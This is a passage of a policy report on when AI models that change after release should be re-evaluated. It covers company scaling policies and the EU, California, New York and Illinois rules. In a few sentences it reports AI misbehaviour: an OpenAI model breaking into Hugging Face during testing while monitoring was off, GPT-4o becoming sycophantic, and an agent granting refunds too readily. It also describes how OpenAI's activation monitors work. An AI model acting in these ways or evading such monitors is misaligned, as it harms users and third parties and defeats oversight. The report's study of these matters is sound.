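An error budget works only if the tests are reliable, and reusing the same test data can make them misleading. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), six researchers, four of whom worked at the FDA, simulated a developer trying to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so any update would be a mistake. The developer tried 50 updates and learned only whether each had passed.

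Without correction for reuse, the developer had a 75% chance of getting at least one inferior update approved. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. By the end, the tests indicated that accuracy had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

Even if a developer learns only whether each change passed, it can gradually fit the model to the quirks of those 100 cases by making more changes like the ones that passed. A developer can do this by accident, as Fibresolve's maker might if it kept reusing the same patients.

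A developer can correct for reuse, but the simplest correction makes updates very hard to approve. Each yes or no may lead the developer to try something different next, so a series of 15 tests has $2^{15}-1 = 32{,}767$ possible tests. Dividing the budget among all of them leaves almost nothing for each. In a second simulation, where the developer mostly proposed good updates, this method approved an average of two. Feng and colleagues raised that to 4.5 by passing on the unused budget from each approved update to later tests. They reached 5.5 by also asking the developer to write down in advance how it expected to update the model. A predetermined change control plan could therefore make good updates easier to approve later, as well as helping the regulator know what to expect.

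The safest remedy is new data for every test, but collecting it can be slow. Sun and colleagues generate it by computer. They studied AI analysts that make statistical decisions, such as whether a new version of a drug delivers the active substance to the body in the same way as the original. Their method simulates studies in which the correct answer is no and counts how often the analyst wrongly answers yes. An update passes only if that error rate is below a fixed limit, and the method keeps the chance of ever approving a version above the limit to at most 0.5%.

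The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds. Without checks, the rate of wrong approvals reached 9.8% for drug studies and 18.3% for experiments with new product features, against a target of 5%. With the checks, the rates were at most 4.5% and 4.4%. The analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power (the ability to detect a real effect) that they would have had with the best valid updates.

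This approach also prevents small losses from adding up, because every version has to meet the same absolute limit. But it needs realistic simulated cases with known answers. Creating them is possible for a drug study with a few dozen volunteers, but much harder for everything people ask a chatbot.

### Changes that combine

All these remedies compare a system with earlier versions of itself, so they can miss the problem in CERRE's hospital example, where an update to the surgical risk score could make the ward's alerts worse. The ward system sets tight alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff don't face constant false alarms. Another system uses the ward system's predictions to help allocate beds and decide who can go home.

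Suppose the ward system treats anyone with a risk above 10% as high-risk, and the update lowers an 80-year-old woman's score from 12% to a more accurate 8%. But the ward system's developers chose the 10% limit when scores for elderly patients were too high, and it may have worked well because of that error. She now gets looser alarm limits, so the alarm may alert staff later if she gets worse. The bed system may also receive a lower prediction of trouble and suggest sending her home sooner.

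Testing the risk score alone would not have caught this, because the score did improve. The ward system would also pass its old tests, because the patient records in them contain the old scores. Somebody has to run the new scores through the other systems before release. CERRE asks how to divide that responsibility when the risk comes from several vendors' products working together, and the law has no clear answer yet. The same thing can happen within one company. OpenAI suspected that several changes to GPT-4o, which had looked good separately, together made it sycophantic.

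### A periodic check on the total

The AI Act doesn't clearly deal with accumulated change. Its definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change", in the singular. A provider that considers each update separately might never find one that qualifies, even if the current system is very different from the one it assessed.

CERRE takes a lenient approach to routine updates but, as a safeguard, suggests periodically reassessing whether small updates have added up to a substantial change. It doesn't propose an interval or a threshold. It also warns that the check would add to the compliance burden, and says regulators should weigh this against the benefit.

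The burden depends on what the check involves. A complete conformity assessment every year could be too much for a small company. Running the original tests on the current version, with some new cases added, would cost much less, and a single comparison would cover every update since the start. That seems a reasonable requirement in exchange for leaving individual updates alone. Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the statistics. Their automatic policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement, so they suggested that experts examine a product thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

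The interval between checks determines how much damage can build up. If a program loses one point of sensitivity a month, the loss will reach 12 points before a yearly check, or three before a quarterly one. A product that changes every few hours could go through hundreds of versions before either check. In the hospital, the check would also have to test the connected systems together, using the scores they receive now.

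## When do frontier developers test a released model again?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, began voluntarily promising periodic checks in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they wouldn't cover a recruitment tool that becomes unfair. Companies use them mainly to decide whether the next model is safe to build and release, and the frameworks' rules for testing an older model again are less exact.

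### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, is a clear example of how a policy based on such thresholds works.

Developers have to define the dangerous ability specifically enough to test for it. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people who have a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

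Testers then need a warning before a model gains the ability. For research, Anthropic chose the easier checkpoint of whether a model could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks by itself. A model that couldn't do those tasks could not replace a researcher, so failing the checkpoint was enough to show that it hadn't reached the threshold.

The safety margin is the distance between a model's tested ability and the threshold. It has to cover any ability the model might gain before the next test, including through improvements that outsiders discover. In its full assessment, Anthropic therefore checked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model.

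Anthropic promised a safeguard for each threshold. A model that reached the weapons threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and against theft of the weights by anyone other than a state. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This rule is sensible for systems that change, because an unclear result leads to more protection.

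In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Because the evidence was inconclusive, OpenAI ran more tests. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, which meant that stronger safeguards were required.

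### Effective compute and the six-month clock

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a fairly precise rule for repeating a full assessment. It first ran quick tests, on existing models as well as new ones where needed, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Either of these was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in dangerous subjects, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold rise in effective compute.
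- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with how efficiently the training method uses it. If $C$ is the increase in computation and $A$ the increase in efficiency, the increase in effective compute is

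$$E = C \times A.$$

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of tripling both training compute and the efficiency of training methods, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling both would reach the old fourfold trigger for re-testing. The measure puts a model trained by better methods on the same scale as one trained on more hardware. Anthropic set a time-based trigger for fine-tuning because it had no good way to measure how much fine-tuning adds to a model's capabilities.

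Measures based on the first stage of training have a similar gap. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after that stage. This loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A trigger for re-testing based on pretraining loss alone would therefore miss a released model that kept improving through reinforcement learning, as Cursor's models do.

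Anthropic originally set a three-month interval between evaluations. In 2024 it disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. It also extended the interval to six months, after finding that the shorter one led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It has since revised the framework.

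The right interval depends on the size of the safety margin. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a margin of $M$ lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold buffer. At the ninefold annual growth in its later example, that buffer would last almost ten months, longer than either interval. If progress were twice as fast, growth would be $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold a year, and the buffer would run out in less than five months, before a six-monthly test.

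Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it couldn't reliably predict a buffer with its techniques, and that in one subject it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Its new policy that year no longer required the sixfold figure.

### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026, replaced the numerical triggers with a publication schedule. Anthropic has amended it several times, and version 3.4, effective from 8 July, appears to be the latest. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models. The report must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. In it, Anthropic must present evidence of what the models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

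A report doesn't necessarily involve a new test. Anthropic must document each model's evaluations and their results, but the policy doesn't explicitly require it to repeat the evaluations for every report. It can also analyse similar models together. A model released in January could therefore appear in an August report with its January results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has about sixty pages on misalignment (when a model's aims or behaviour conflict with what its developer intended). This analysis concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, with about one page on other models.

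Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. It must do so when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model deployed inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The 30-day limit is therefore much narrower than a general duty to report new capabilities. Public release alone doesn't bring a model under it, and the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, however long the model has had the capability.

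Under a separate 30-day allowance, the reports can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. If a model changed every day, its report could be 30 versions out of date when published, and the next report might be six months away.

### The case for and against the change

The new policy also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. This change most worried Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports.

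Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Testing had also become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

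Williams and Freund came to accept much of this argument. The earlier pause commitment had an escape clause, and they preferred openness about the company's constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Outside review is required mainly when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

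For a model already in use, losing the numerical trigger matters at least as much as losing the pause. A fourfold rise is a crude measure, but staff and outside reviewers can check it, whereas Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable." Although the new policy does more to make the company explain its risks, it is less clear about when another test is due.

The automated-research threshold has also become less closely tied to testing any particular model. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, which would make any given safety margin last half as long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, did not place that model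 over the threshold, though it described the assessment as uncertain.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not by itself get older models tested again. Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This may help more, because the evaluators could notice changes between reports if their work includes models already on sale.

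### OpenAI's automated tests

OpenAI has put more emphasis on automated testing. It explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up, alongside "deep dives" by experts. It also committed to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerged.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework as saying that OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Somebody may later get more out of the same model, even if its weights never change, which is a good reason to test released models again. The "new evidence" trigger is broad enough to include what customers discover, but it works only if somebody collects the evidence and recognises that it matters.

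In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). One reason was Astra, and the other was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December.

OpenAI has already added a form of continuous monitoring. Classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) check the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This requires about 20% more computation. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and applied it to all of Astra's tool use from 7 August.

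The monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic's triggers could fail in the same way. If developers examine a model closely only after judging that it has become more dangerous, the models they underestimate will get the least attention.

### Three ways a released model can change

Suppose a developer updates its model every day, and each update adds 1% to its effective compute. After about 140 days, effective compute will have quadrupled. Anthropic's old rule would then have required a full assessment, because it measured growth from the last fully assessed version. Under the current policy, the model would appear in the next Risk Report, and a significant enough gain should lead to an analysis sooner.

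OpenAI's automated tests suit daily updates best because they can run on every update, though they could still miss a change like GPT-4o's sycophancy. Anthropic's rule for newly released models wouldn't require a separate analysis of an update that makes a model refuse less without making it more capable.

Suppose an assistant keeps notes on a user's laboratory work and gets steadily better at planning experiments, while its weights stay the same. If evaluators test it with an empty memory, it will score about the same as it did on release, so neither Anthropic's old effective-compute trigger nor an automated test suite will detect the improvement. The old six-month rule might have applied, since it covered fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. A Risk Report would cover the underlying model, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require tests with the kind of notes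 users build up.

In the third case, a chemical company has its own copy of a model, whose weights change every night in response to the company's work. The developer may never see the new weights. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover "publicly deployed models", and one customer's altered copy arguably isn't one. The 30-day rule would apply only if Anthropic itself were using the copy. OpenAI might reassess its safeguards if the customer reported something alarming, but the customer may see no reason to report a copy that has become more useful.

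| Trigger | Developer's daily update | Memory that improves with use | Customer's copy that changes its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold effective compute (Anthropic, until February 2026) | Yes, once the gains add up | Only if the tests include realistic memories | No, unless the developer tests the copy |
| Six months of accumulated improvements (Anthropic, until February 2026) | Yes | Probably, though the memory might be empty in the test | Probably not |
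| Risk Report every three to six months (Anthropic) | Yes, though perhaps without new tests | Covers the model, but not necessarily the memories | Probably not |
| Release of a significantly more capable model (Anthropic) | If Anthropic judges the gain significant | Unclear, because there is no new model | No |
| Greater risk from an internal model, within 30 days (Anthropic) | Only for internal use | Only for internal use | No |
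| Automated tests of improved models (OpenAI) | Yes | Only if the tests include realistic memories | No, unless OpenAI tests the copy |
| New evidence about safeguards (OpenAI) | If someone finds it | If someone finds it | If it reaches OpenAI |

### Can a safety margin cover later learning?

The customer's copy is the hardest to test after release, so much of the protection has to come from the margin set beforehand. Developers can allow for some later learning in that margin because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues noted, they already test versions with extra training. If a model remains far below a weapons threshold even after experts have spent weeks training it on chemistry, a customer's copy is unlikely to cross it in its first few days.

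That reassurance weakens as the copy learns more than the testers taught it. A copy that trains every night for a year might see far more chemistry than the experts used. The formula for how long a margin lasts needs a growth rate, and nobody has a reliable one for this kind of learning. Effective compute describes how developers build models, and learning from a customer's work may progress differently. Copies will also differ, so a margin wide enough for the average customer may be too narrow for a few.

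A capability margin also can't protect against a change in how a model uses the abilities it already has. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, for example, needed no new ability to start granting refunds too readily. If a developer relies on a model's refusals, a wide margin on a knowledge test won't show whether the model will keep refusing.

For some of the most dangerous abilities, leading developers no longer rely on a margin. OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards on such models have to keep working while the models learn.

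Some safeguards are separate from the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and these don't automatically become more permissive when a customer's copy learns to refuse less. But a customer who runs the weights on its own computers can leave the classifiers out. Developers that offer models with changing weights should therefore either keep the copies on their own servers, where they can also test them, or set their safety margin on the assumption that the model's refusals will disappear.

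## What do frontier-AI rules require when a released model changes?

Companies can change their own re-testing policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its numerical triggers, but they can't change the law. The European Union and California already have rules for the most capable models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. All four address models that change after release. The EU rules can require a new assessment, while the state laws mostly require a new document.

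### Lighter tests and full assessments in the EU

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Providers must assess and reduce the risks, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) describes how they can do so. Independent experts drafted the code for the EU AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models.

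The duties underlying the code apply whether or not a provider signs it. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Under Measure 1.2 of the code, providers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify in a safety framework. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training, a stage of development or a wider group of users. It could also be a rise in the computing power the model uses for each answer, or a change in its "affordances" (what its set-up allows it to do, such as sending emails). The tests can be automated and needn't meet the code's full scientific standards. A provider that updates its model every day could therefore test every update or only once a month, as long as it can justify the choice.

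If these tests, monitoring or incident reports reveal something worrying, the provider must investigate further or carry out a full assessment. A full assessment involves identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the provider adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Outside evaluators normally take part. The code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation.

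### When the old justification no longer holds

Before release, a provider sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must also list in the report the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. For example, a provider that argues its model is safe partly because it refuses 99% of requests for help with dangerous viruses could list a refusal rate below 97% as such a condition. The provider would then have set its own trigger for re-evaluation.

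Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The EU AI Office's code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
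- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better tests have appeared, or something else suggests that the old assessment was materially wrong.

The list is broader than the triggers in company policies. It covers an unchanged model if researchers have since learned how to test it properly. It covers both tendencies and abilities, so a model that starts to refuse less could need a new assessment even if it is no more capable. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update might still not have needed one, because this part of the code applies to flattery only when it creates a risk on a very large scale.

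To update the report, the provider must carry out a full assessment, although it can keep earlier results that are still appropriate. It must also compare the current model with the justification it gave the AI Office, not only with the previous version, so many small changes can be counted together. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification is less clear about whether small changes add up.

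### The six-month update

Providers must also update the report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. This requirement is stricter than Anthropic's policy for its Risk Reports, but the code has three exceptions.

A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. That is easy to show for a model with frozen weights and the same tools. If the model learns from its users, the provider would have to test it to find out whether the exception applied, so the exception would save little work.

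The provider also doesn't have to make the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This makes sense for a company that is about to write a new report anyway. But the older model may then no longer be among the company's most capable. If so, the six-month schedule stops applying to it, even if many people still use it and it keeps learning, and only the general duty in Measure 7.6 remains.

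The last exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified. The reference must normally have been through a full assessment, unless it was already on the market when the code came out. Comparing against a fixed reference helps to stop small changes from adding up unnoticed. The newer model must score no higher on quick tests of dangerous and general abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in its tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. This last condition is weak because it covers only known differences. The quick tests measure what a model can do, so a provider that doesn't test refusals may not know that they have declined.

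### Is learning a deliberate change?

The deadline for a new assessment depends on how the change came about. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the justification, the provider must finish the full assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. For any other material change, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The code doesn't specify how long that is.

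If the developer of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, trains it to find security holes and releases the improved version, the change is deliberate, so the assessment has to come first. If a customer finds a way to get much better attacks from the existing version, the developer has a reasonable time to respond, and CodeBot can apparently stay on sale in the meantime if the risks are still acceptable. But CodeBot might instead become good at attacks because its weights change as security researchers use it.

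There is a good case for calling these weight changes deliberate. The developer chose to allow them, decided what the system would reward, and could switch the learning off. The EU AI Office's code gives further training after the main training run as its example of a material change, and weight updates during use are a form of further training. The code also instructs signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. It would be odd if a company could get a longer deadline by removing the engineer who approved each update.

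The wording also reasonably supports the opposing reading. It describes a provider that changes a model, has time to assess it, and then makes the change available. When weights change in use, there is no such interval, because the model is already on the market. Nobody chose what CodeBot learned, and its developer could find out only by monitoring it, which is how providers are meant to discover other changes under the code. The strict reading would also come close to banning weight updates in use for the most capable models, since a provider cannot spend 20 business days assessing an update that takes effect immediately. The drafters knew that models might learn, as they listed the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and they would probably have written a ban if they had wanted one.

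The most workable approach is to tie assessment to the provider's decisions. Switching on learning is a decision, so the provider should assess it beforehand, including what the model could foreseeably learn. The code supports this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment. Releasing a new checkpoint to everyone, as Cursor does, is also a decision, even if software triggers the release automatically. Anything the model learns between those decisions fits better under the rule for discovered changes.

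The time limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the change, so a company that monitors its model badly gets longer to act than one that monitors it well. The code does require monitoring after release, so the AI Office could treat a late discovery as a separate failure. It would be better for the office to settle this question in guidance before a major provider releases a model of this kind.

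Providers add a memory feature deliberately, and it could materially change what a model can do. The notes that build up afterwards are not really part of the model, and this part of the code covers models, not the systems around them. But providers must still consider other software that the model will foreseeably work with, which should include its memory.

Providers also have to tell the AI Office, in general terms, how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. This is a little like the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices, except that it doesn't give the provider permission to make the changes. A change announced in June may still need a full assessment in September.

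### The same model throughout its life

None of these European duties depends on whether an update has produced a new model. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), section 2.2 says that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the original provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The model remains the same model in law, even if it behaves quite differently. (Other rules apply when another company modifies it, and the test for that uses the amount of computing power involved.)

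Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could have counted as creating a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Providers would have had to decide after every round of training whether they had created a new model, much as providers of high-risk systems must decide whether a modification is substantial.

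Under the final rule, a provider can't escape its duties by describing an update as minor, because it must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously. It must also keep the model's technical documentation up to date. The drawback is that no particular update automatically triggers a full assessment. The European Commission expects providers to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions, but leaves the details to the provider and the code.

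The rule may also help providers of older models. Those that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A provider that has retrained such a model every month since could argue that it is still the old model and that the later deadline applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

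Training after release can bring a model under the stricter rules for the first time. Providers must keep track of the computing power that they use throughout a model's life, because the $10^{25}$ threshold applies to the total. Suppose a company releases a model after $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and then spends $5 \times 10^{21}$ on an update every day. It will reach the threshold after

$$\frac{10^{25} - 9\times 10^{24}}{5\times 10^{21}} = 200 \text{ days}.$$

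The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of knowing that it will. Because the company can make this calculation on the first day, it shouldn't wait until the 200th day to give notice.

If a provider gives every customer a copy that learns separately, all the copies the provider trains are versions of one model. The code doesn't require the provider to test each copy. In the code's glossary, "model" generally covers the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. A provider with a million copies could concentrate its testing on the most capable ones, but it would first need a way to find them.

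### California's "substantially modified version"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". All developers covered by the law must give basic information, such as the release date and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

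The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. A company's criterion could be a fourfold rise in effective compute, a new capability threshold or any change to the weights.

Leaving a number out of the statute was reasonable, because any number would soon have been out of date. But the companies that must publish the reports also decide when they are due. This freedom has some limits for large developers, which must follow their own frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change to one, publish the new version and their reasons. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but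 they don't have to publish a framework, so there may be no written definition to hold them to.

The California Legislature also left unclear which earlier version a developer should compare an update with. If developers compare each update only with the one before, small changes could again add up without any of them counting as substantial. Comparing with the version in the last transparency report fits the law's purpose much better, and a careful company would write that comparison into its framework.

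Weight updates during use cause the same difficulty as in Europe. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, which sounds like a single act on a particular date. A model that changes while people are using it becomes available in its new form without any such act, so a developer could say that it deployed the model only once, at the original release.

Even when a report is due, the law doesn't directly require another test. The developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, and the framework might allow it to rely on those for the previous version. It can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so it would risk breaking the law if it presented old results as though they described the new version. The law also sets a threshold for catastrophe that most drift would fall far below: more than 50 deaths or serious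 injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

SB 53 is much clearer about computing power. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies later. A model released after $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations would exceed that threshold if its developer used another $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to fine-tune it. It would then arguably be a new frontier model, so the developer would owe a report whether or not the last modification was substantial.

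### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law. An earlier version had covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

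From 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a substantially modified model in New York, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Large developers must again explain how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A company can therefore use one definition for both states.

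The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) largely copies the same duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the act doesn't define a substantial modification either. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

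Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York does. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under a May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the auditor could have no financial interest in the developer and would need access to unredacted documents. The auditor would report any material departure from the rules, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

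An audit like this could make the vague term "substantially modified" more meaningful. The auditor could compare a year's updates with the developer's own definition and ask why some of them had no transparency report. But the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to test the model again. A company that defines the term very narrowly could pass every year even if its model changes a lot. The audit may also come months after an update that should have had a report.

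### Proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, so the state duties on modified models could still apply.

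Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Whether a changed model needed approval again would depend largely on what counts as a release. If updates didn't need approval, companies would have a reason to call their next model an update.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both ideas suit changing models better than a single approval does, because evaluators already inside a company could examine a model between releases. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it seems less likely to produce a firm national rule on when to retest a modified model.

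Among the rules that already exist, the developer nearly always makes the first decision:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, lighter tests | Trigger points in the provider's framework | When the model reaches each point | The provider, which must justify its choice |
| EU code, deliberate change | The change materially undermines the safety justification | Full assessment and updated report before the change is available | The provider, under the AI Office's supervision |
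| EU code, other material change | New abilities, tendencies or uses, an incident, or better tests undermine the justification | A reasonable time after the provider becomes aware | The provider, under the AI Office's supervision |
| EU code, regular update | The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | At least every six months, with three exceptions | The code sets the interval; the provider judges whether an exception applies |
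| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Report before or at deployment | The developer; the attorney general can go to court |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Report before or at deployment | The developer, using its own criteria |
| Illinois SB 315, modified models | New or substantially modified frontier model | Report before or at deployment | The developer, using its own criteria |
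| Illinois SB 315, audit | The company is a large frontier developer | Every year from 2028 | The law sets the interval; an independent auditor judges compliance |

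## What should set off a new test?

Nearly all the rules for frontier models let the developer judge when a model has changed enough to matter. A firmer rule needs a re-evaluation trigger, which requires the developer to test again even if it sees no reason to. There are five main kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
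| A date, such as every six months | Slow change that nobody noticed | Harm between two tests | A predictable sum, partly wasted on systems that haven't changed | Reuse old data, or make big changes just after the test |
| A named event, such as a new model or tool | Deliberate changes, before users get them | Automatic learning, which has no launch date | More for every change | Call the change routine, or don't announce it |
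| An amount of new training or data | Many small steps that add up | One experience with a large effect | Very little, since software can keep count | Restart the count with each version |
| Measured drift | Changed behaviour, whatever the cause | Behaviour that nobody measures | Constant testing and some false alarms | Pick easy tests, or set the baseline late |
| An incident | Harm that nobody thought to test for | Harm that the victims can't see | Little until something goes wrong | Make complaints difficult, or blame the user |

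### New York's annual audits

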